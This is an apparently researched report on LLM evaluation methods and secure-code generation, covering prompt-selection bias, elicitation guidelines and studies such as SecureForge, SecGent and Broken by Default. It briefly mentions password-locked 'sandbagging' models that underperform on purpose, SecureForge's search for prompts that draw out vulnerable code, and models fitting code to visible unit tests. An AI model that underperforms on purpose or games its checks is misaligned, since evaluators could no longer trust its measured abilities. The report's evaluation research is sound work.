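Choosing the prompt with the highest score favours prompts that were lucky over prompts that are better, as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested it in automatic systems that repeatedly rewrite a prompt and keep the best version. In nine settings, with 8 to 256 test items for choosing a version, the chosen version's score was too high by about as much as a model of random noise predicts.

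Published scores may also reflect a favorable choice of prompt. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) compared the reported scores of embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search, with their scores across many plausible prompts. Most reported scores were above the median for those prompts. The paper calls this "prompt hacking" and notes that it need not be deliberate, since a developer may report the score from the prompt that worked best during development.

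The simplest remedy is a held-out test, in which the evaluator chooses the best prompt on one set of tasks and scores it once on another. In the example, the winner would then average 50% on new tasks. Its score could still be off by several points in either direction, but it would no longer be biased upward. C needs a held-out test too, because keeping the best of several fine-tuning runs inflates that score and makes prompting look worse than it is.

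Giving every prompt the same tasks also helps, because no prompt can then score higher just by getting easier ones. Suppose the model always solves 40 of the 100 tasks, never solves another 40, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 20. The highest score among the 20 prompts now averages about 54%. If the evaluator runs every task ten times with each prompt, that average falls to about 51%. More runs don't correct for an unrepresentative set of tasks, though, so an evaluator needs many tasks as well as many runs.

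Shared tasks also allow a paired comparison, which looks only at the tasks where two prompts gave different results. Imagine that a plain prompt solves 45 of 100 tasks and a security prompt solves 55:

| | Security prompt succeeds | Security prompt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt succeeds | 40 | 5 |
| Plain prompt fails | 15 | 40 |

If the two scores are treated as independent, the probability of a gap this large by chance is about 0.16, which is almost no evidence that the prompts differ. McNemar's test is paired and uses only the 20 tasks on which the prompts disagreed. If the prompts were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur about 4% of the time, which is reasonable evidence of a difference. Taylor and colleagues used McNemar's test on 100 samples to confirm that the password raised their sandbagging models' scores.

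Some statistical methods also try to correct for the winner's curse. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares two of them, PromptEval and SIREN, on maths questions. PromptEval underestimated the chosen prompt's performance when it had few results and overestimated it when it had many. SIREN stayed within 0.21 percentage points of the correct value throughout. A held-out set is easier to understand and needs no such correction, but it uses up tasks.

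### What evaluators' guidelines ask for

NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, develops shared methods for testing AI. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) advises evaluators to divide tasks into three separate sets: two to five for exploring by hand, 70% to 80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% to be used once, for the final score. The document lists tuning on the tasks used for the reported result among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

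With a small benchmark, this division leaves few tasks to measure with. A quarter of 200 tasks is 50, and a score of 50% on 50 tasks has a standard error of 7 points, so noise could easily hide a real gain of 10 points. NAAIMES describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of tasks matters more.

The document also asks evaluators to run each task several times, because answers can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness. They should record every configuration they tried, including the ones they discarded, so that readers can allow for luck when the reported prompt was, for example, the best of 20.

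For comparisons between models, NAAIMES recommends the same scoring for every model but allows different prompts when the aim is to find out what each one can do. Khan argues that a good prompt for one model may not suit a stronger one. An evaluator therefore has to search for a good prompt for each model, with about the same effort each time. Otherwise the model that received more attention will seem more capable.

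A checklist from Britain's AI Security Institute calls for a proper baseline, a pilot study and safeguards against test answers leaking into the elicitation. The institute's researchers report methods that failed as well as those that worked. The institute also notes that people differ in skill, knowledge and computing power. This suggests reporting several values of C, such as one for a programmer who can only change the prompt and another for a team that can fine-tune the model.

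To avoid underestimating dangerous abilities, METR's guidelines let evaluators discount failures they judge spurious, which would distort a comparison of prompts. Evaluators first improve the model's performance on a set of development tasks, addressing at least the five most important causes of failure. They then run the test tasks, where they may repair a spurious failure and continue, or count the run as a success. If they classed every forgotten query parameter as spurious, the model would score as though it always remembered, whichever prompt it was given. METR acknowledges that its method can overestimate a model if evaluators wrongly treat failures as spurious.

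METR's guidelines include several checks on the elicitation itself. Frequent failures on easy tasks suggest that it was poor. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks suggests that the evaluators fitted their methods too closely to the development tasks. METR also suggests testing the whole procedure on a password-locked model, to see whether it draws out an ability the model is known to have.

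Finally, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR recommends checking this afterwards by having another team try to beat the score.

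## How much of the security gap is elicitation?

For strong models and common weaknesses, much of the security gap seems to come from elicitation, but simply telling a model to write secure code closes little of the gap. Models do much better when they first list what could go wrong, or when they test and repair their programs afterwards. No experiment has measured all three scores in the gap formula under full controls, but several from 2025 and 2026 allow rough estimates.

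### Models that recognise their own flaws

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) gave seven models 500 security-sensitive programming tasks, 100 each on memory allocation, integer arithmetic, authentication, cryptography and input handling. Their checker, COBALT, found a weakness in 55.8% of the 3,500 programs. Rates ranged from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o.

One flaw appeared in the code of all seven models. A C program often asks for memory to hold a list of n numbers, each of which takes up four bytes. Here is an unguarded request, followed by a standard fix:

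```c
int *make_list(size_t n) {
    return malloc(n * sizeof(int));
}

int *make_list_guarded(size_t n) {
    if (n > SIZE_MAX / sizeof(int))
        return NULL;
    return malloc(n * sizeof(int));
}
```

Suppose the computer stores sizes in 32 bits, so the largest size is 4,294,967,295. If n is 1,073,741,825, the product should be 4,294,967,300, but the count starts again from zero and the result is 4. The program gets room for one number, then writes about a billion, and the extra ones overwrite whatever comes next in memory. The guarded version rejects any n that would cause this.

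COBALT finds such patterns in the code and passes the arithmetic to Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula. Here Z3 looks for a 32-bit n that makes the product smaller than n. Blain and Noiseux call a flaw "formally proven" when Z3 finds such a value. The proof covers only the multiplication, not whether the rest of the program would let an attacker choose that n. On a 64-bit computer, n would have to exceed about 4.6 quintillion for the product to overflow. Some of the flaws are real, since the researchers attacked seven selected programs and six of the attacks worked, including four memory errors and an SQL injection.

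In a smaller experiment with 50 tasks and five models, the researchers ran every task again with an instruction to follow security best practices, guard against integer overflow and write production-ready code.

| Model | Vulnerable programs, plain request | With the security instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 66% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 62% |
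| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 60% |
| Average | 64.8% | 60.8% |

The drop is 10 programs out of 250, which could easily be chance. Blain and Noiseux report modest gains in authentication and cryptography and almost no change in memory allocation, but they give no figures by category. The memory result is surprising because the instruction named the problem. They think that C code on the internet so rarely contains the guard that the models learned to leave it out. Some programs may also have contained a guard that COBALT's patterns did not recognise.

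The researchers then asked each model to review its own programs with proven flaws for security problems. The models reported a vulnerability in 70 of the 89 programs (78.7%), ranging from 12 of 18 for GPT-4o to 17 of 17 for Mistral Large. At most 22 of these programs were in Python, so the models must have flagged at least 48 C programs. This suggests that they knew something about memory and arithmetic errors that they did not use when writing the code.

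The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the models reviewed no safe programs, and asking a model to look for security problems encourages it to report some. A model can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that correctly reported that a program used memory after releasing it, but named the wrong function as the one that released it. When researchers checked explanations from four leading models by hand, they often found invented facts.

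Other evidence suggests that models can tell flawed code from sound code. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) points out that tools built on language models increasingly find unknown flaws in software that experts have examined closely. It also cites findings that model-written C often lacks bounds and overflow checks. But searching a large project over many attempts is a different test from reviewing one short program once.

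In their summary, Blain and Noiseux compare the 78.7% rate at which models recognise flaws with the 55.8% rate at which they write them. The figures come from different tasks and partly different models. On the 50 tasks used for the review, the models wrote vulnerable code 64.8% of the time. In the researchers' tests, CodeQL flagged none of the 90 proven flaws from those tasks. Blain and Noiseux founded the company Cobalt AI, so they have an interest in showing that their checker finds what others miss.

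### System prompts tuned against an analyser

If a short instruction does little, a longer one might do more, and software can search for it. *SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes a system prompt for a particular model by trial and error. The system needs only Semgrep, a free static analysis tool, and the ability to send requests to the model.

The system first turns entries from MITRE's list of the 25 most important weaknesses into ordinary programming requests and removes any mention of attacks. It sends each request to the model and keeps the request if Semgrep flags at least one of the programs the model writes. The researchers collected 20 requests per weakness, or 500 in all, and held back half for the final test.

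Next the system expands the other 250 into a much larger collection. It asks a model to rewrite a request as a different task that needs the same skills, then measures how often the new request leads to flawed code. It decides whether to move to the rewrite by comparing the two failure rates:

```
chance of keeping the rewrite = min(1, new failure rate / old failure rate)
```

If the old request produces flawed code 60% of the time and the rewrite 30%, the system keeps the rewrite half the time. If the rewrite produces flawed code more often than the old request, the system always keeps it. Each new rewrite starts from the last request kept, so the requests drift away from the original while still tending to cause failures. This process was up to twice as successful as repeatedly rewording the original at finding requests that lead to vulnerable code, and it produced 80,000 requests.

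In the last step, the system tries a system prompt on some of these requests. GPT-5.4 receives the resulting programs, with the weaknesses and line numbers that Semgrep reported, and proposes a better prompt. An algorithm called GEPA keeps the best candidates and repeats the process. The search cost about $150 per model on average.

Einstein and colleagues compared the result with those from three simpler prompts. The first just asked for the code. The second reminded the model to write production code, for example without debugging output. The third added that a static analyser would check for CWEs and that the code should be secure. The researchers describe this last prompt as including information about the weakness under test, although its printed instruction doesn't name one. Even with this prompt, the models wrote vulnerable code 23% of the time on the 250 held-back tasks, and 12.7%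 of all programs were vulnerable but passed their tests.

The optimised prompts lowered vulnerability rates by up to 48%, while the share of programs passing unit tests stayed about the same. The researchers show the rates for individual models only in charts. *Custom Prompts for Safer Code*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives some of them, counting only programs that passed their tests:

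| Model | Asked for secure code | Optimised prompt | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.8% | 10.1% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21.4% | 12.4% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 22.1% | 15.6% | 29% |
| All ten models, average | 20.1% | 11.8% | 41% |

For the average, the article describes a prompt that listed the weaknesses to avoid. It is unclear whether the other rows use the same prompt or the simpler reminder.

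The test included only tasks that a model had already failed at least once, so 23% is not the rate an ordinary programmer would see. This selection could also exaggerate the gain over the plain request. If the score for the plain request includes the failures that got tasks selected, a fresh run would score better even with the same prompt. The comparison with the two security-aware prompts is fairer because every program in it was written after the selection.

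The search also rewarded prompts that eliminated Semgrep warnings, and the final score counted Semgrep warnings too. A prompt could therefore lead a model to avoid the patterns Semgrep detects without making the code much safer in other ways. Semgrep's coverage is narrow: in Blain and Noiseux's comparison, it flagged 6.4% of programs, while COBALT reported weaknesses in 64.8% of the same programs. Running CodeQL on the code generated from the optimized prompts, or attacking that code, would show how much of the gain is real.

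There is some evidence that the prompts also help on tasks that were not used to find them. Einstein and colleagues tried them on 203 such Python tasks, which programmers had given to coding agents in real projects. The share of programs that passed their unit tests and had no Semgrep warning rose by up to 13.5%, and the strongest GPT models benefited most. The unit tests were a fairly easy standard, because a model wrote them and the coding model could see them.

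An optimised prompt does more than frame the task, because it contains rules that the search drew from thousands of failures. But the prompt was the same for every task, and under METR's guidelines a failure is spurious if one standing instruction removes it. The models therefore probably already had most of the skill that these programs needed.

### Hints that a model writes for itself

A prompt adds no outside knowledge if the model writes the hints itself. In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to list five weaknesses that a programmer might introduce in a given task. They then gave each model the task again, along with its own list and an instruction to avoid those weaknesses. For a function that deletes an image whose name comes from a web request, one hint was that an attacker could change the name to delete other files.

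The tasks came from three Python benchmarks, and each task was built around one target weakness. The researchers used CodeQL to check each program for the target weakness and for any weakness at all. They did not test whether the programs worked.

GPT-4o improved the most. On the SecCodePLT benchmark, its rate for the target weakness fell from 15.0% to 2.6%. It scored highest of the eight models on the usual programming tests, but with plain requests it wrote the most vulnerable code on this benchmark. With its own hints, it became one of the two safest. Models can therefore rank very differently by default performance than by capability.

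The smaller and older models gained little. CodeLlama 7B stayed at 9.8% on SecCodePLT, and GPT-3.5 got worse on another benchmark, SecurityEval, where its score rose from 12.4% to 22.3% (lower is better). The average improvement across all eight models was 1.1 to 2.8 points.

The quality of the hints explains part of the difference. On the 754 of 1,071 SecCodePLT tasks where GPT-4o's list included the target weakness and described it accurately, the model's vulnerability rate fell from 13.9% to zero. It could already identify the likely mistake and avoid it, but the plain request did not elicit that ability. On the 306 tasks where its list missed the target, the rate still fell from 17.6% to 8.2%, perhaps because any list of dangers leads the model to write more careful code.

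Yan and colleagues also gave the models only the official name of the target weakness. GPT-4o's rate dropped to 1.2%, and a fuller explanation written by GPT-4o lowered it only to 1.1%. The name alone was enough, so GPT-4o must have known the remedies. In earlier tests where a list of several weaknesses did not help, the extra ones may have distracted the models.

Having models repair their code after writing it also worked. Yan and colleagues showed each model the CodeQL warnings about its program and asked for a corrected version. On CyberSecEval, a benchmark based on real code, the share of GPT-4o's programs with any weakness fell from 37.7% to 20.2%, compared with 30.5% when it used its own hints. CodeQL both supplied the warnings and scored the repairs, so this result has the same problem as SecureForge's.

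### Tests that a model writes for itself

*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) avoided this problem by hiding the final tests from the model. Its benchmark, CWEval, has 119 tasks in five programming languages. The main result is the joint pass rate, the share of programs that both pass a functional test and survive an attack.

The SecGent method first has a model describe a careless version of the program. It searches the CWE catalogue with that description and picks the five most relevant entries. Before any code exists, the model being tested writes one functional test and one security test. It then writes the program without seeing these tests. If the program fails a test, the model gets the error message and up to two attempts at a repair. SecGent accepts a repair only if it passes more tests and breaks nothing that worked.

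Al Mamun and Uddin tried this on four open models and on Claude Sonnet 5.5, the newest model in any of these experiments. They compared it with a plain request, a request for secure code that came with five CWE descriptions, and a setup where a second agent reviewed the program.

| Method | Sonnet 5.5: works | Sonnet 5.5: works and is safe | Sonnet 5.5: works but is unsafe | Open models: work and are safe |
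|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 84.7% | 81.2% | 3.5% | 51.7% |
| CWE descriptions added | 89.6% | 86.6% | 3.0% | 61.9% |
| Second agent reviews | 89.9% | 87.9% | 2.0% | 59.1% |
| SecGent | 92.8% | 92.1% | 0.7% | 71.6% |

After a plain request, 96% of the working programs Sonnet 5.5 wrote were safe, compared with about 71% for the open models. Of Sonnet's 10.9-point gain with SecGent, 8.1 points came from getting more programs to work and only 2.8 from making working programs safe. The newest model had little security gap left to close on CWEval. However, the benchmark was public before Sonnet 5.5 appeared, so the model may have seen some of the tasks, and these short functions are easier than real projects.

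Security advice sometimes broke the open models' programs. One task is to write a function that stores a value in the header of a web response. An attacker who includes a line break in the value can add their own headers. With a plain request, Qwen3-Coder-30B's code didn't check for line breaks. With the CWE descriptions in the prompt, the code checked for them but also rejected normal values, such as a list of languages. With SecGent, it rejected only the line breaks, and four of the five programs passed both tests.

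Al Mamun and Uddin also tested GEPA, the algorithm behind SecureForge, on the open models, with much worse results. On 48 held-back tasks, one small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, had a joint pass rate of 23.3% with a GEPA prompt and 64.2% with SecGent. Each model improved its own prompt using only 71 training tasks, whereas SecureForge had GPT-5.4 write the prompts and drew on tens of thousands of requests. The quality of an optimised prompt seems to be limited by the model and the examples used to produce it.

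### Training models to write safer code

Fine-tuning is the other obvious way to close the gap. SVEN (2023) leaves the model unchanged and trains a short sequence of numbers that goes before the prompt and steers the model toward safe code. SafeCoder (2024) fine-tunes the model itself on instructions and secure programs. ProSec (2025) generates risky scenarios and trains a model on them in repeated rounds. Yan and colleagues also mention SecureCode, which uses reinforcement learning to reward a model both for code that works and for code that is safe.

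These methods provide different evidence about whether the model already had the skill. SVEN's sequence is too small to hold much new knowledge, so a gain from it would suggest elicitation. Gains from SafeCoder or ProSec could come from knowledge in the training examples.

Einstein and colleagues object that such training requires access to the model's weights, which companies like OpenAI and Anthropic don't release, and that it can make a model worse at ordinary programming. They were arguing for prompts as an alternative, but programmers who use a commercial assistant do lack that access. This also limits the estimates below. None of the four prompting experiments included a fine-tuned version of the same model, so the strongest method in each may fall short of what the model can do.

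### What share of the gap does prompting close?

Two of the experiments include a plain score, a score with a better prompt and a score with a stronger method on the same tasks, so the formula from the previous section gives the share of the gap that the better prompt closed. That prompt is GPT-4o's own list of hints in one experiment and, for the models on CWEval, the request with CWE descriptions.

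| Model, benchmark and measure | Plain request | Better prompt | Best method | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SecCodePLT, target weakness | 15.0% | 2.6% | 1.1% | 89% |
| GPT-4o, SecurityEval, target weakness | 25.6% | 13.2% | 8.3% | 72% |
| GPT-4o, CyberSecEval, target weakness | 17.1% | 8.7% | 7.8% | 90% |
| GPT-4o, SecCodePLT, any weakness | 18.0% | 12.5% | 5.2% | 43% |
| GPT-4o, SecurityEval, any weakness | 41.3% | 24.0% | 13.2% | 62% |
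| GPT-4o, CyberSecEval, any weakness | 37.7% | 30.5% | 19.3% | 39% |
| Sonnet 5.5, CWEval, joint pass rate | 81.2% | 86.6% | 92.1% | about 50% |
| Four open models, CWEval, joint pass rate | 51.7% | 61.9% | 71.6% | about 50% |

GPT-4o's hints closed 72% to 90% of the gap for the weakness each task was built around, but only 39% to 62% when all weaknesses were counted. A program usually has several potential weaknesses, and a list of five doesn't cover them all. On CyberSecEval, the average program triggered warnings about 3.6 different weaknesses.

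The best method for GPT-4o was either a full explanation of the target weakness or a repair based on CodeQL's warnings. Both use outside information, so the last part of the gap is not purely elicitation. The SecCodePLT rows leave out the repair results, which can't be right as printed because they show the target weakness in 7.7% of GPT-4o's programs but any weakness at all in only 3.7%.

The shares are rough. SecurityEval has 121 tasks, so the difference between 13.2% and 8.3% is six programs. The GPT-4o rows also don't measure whether the code worked, and in the CWEval rows the prompt's gain includes programs that it made work as well as those that it made safe.

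A plain security instruction does much worse. Blain and Noiseux's checker found 162 vulnerable programs among 250, or 64.8%, and the models recognised the flaws in 70 of them. Blain and Noiseux didn't ask the models to repair those flaws, but if the models had repaired all 70 correctly, 92 vulnerable programs would have remained, or 36.8%. That is a drop of 28 points. The security instruction lowered the rate by 4 points, which is 14% of that gap. The real share could be higher, because some repairs would have failed, or lower, because they didn't ask the models to review the 72 vulnerable programs whose flaws Z3 had not proven.

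### Which flaws yield to prompting

The clearest successes involve weaknesses with a standard fix of a line or two, such as cleaning user input before it reaches a system command or a web page. When GPT-4o's own hints described the right weakness, CodeQL found none of the 21 weaknesses in SecCodePLT, including command injection and code injection.

Yan and colleagues argue that flaws are harder to prevent when the fix involves several steps or settings, as with attacks that use a file path to reach other folders. Their own figures don't support this very well. When the hints were accurate, six of the eight models had exactly the same rate for path attacks as for cross-site scripting, a web attack the researchers count among the easy cases. Their argument does fit the earlier experiment with written remedies, in which flaws fell much less in C than in Java and Python.

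In SecureForge, the optimised prompts reduced almost every type of weakness. The two exceptions were code injection, where a program runs text supplied by an attacker, and missing login checks. The researchers suspect that the models wrote code to suit the unit tests they could see, and that this made injection easier. Whether a page needs a login depends on the whole application, and a request for a single file often doesn't include that information. When the model lacks it, a missing login check reflects neither missing skill nor poor elicitation.

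Memory allocation flaws are the hardest to classify. The models recognised many of them when reviewing their own C programs, yet an instruction that mentioned overflow changed almost nothing. If the reviews were sound, a separate repair step should help where the reminder did not. Blain and Noiseux could test this by asking the models to fix the programs flagged as unsafe, and by adding safe programs to measure how often the models raise false alarms. SecureForge doesn't answer the question because it tested only Python, which manages memory automatically.
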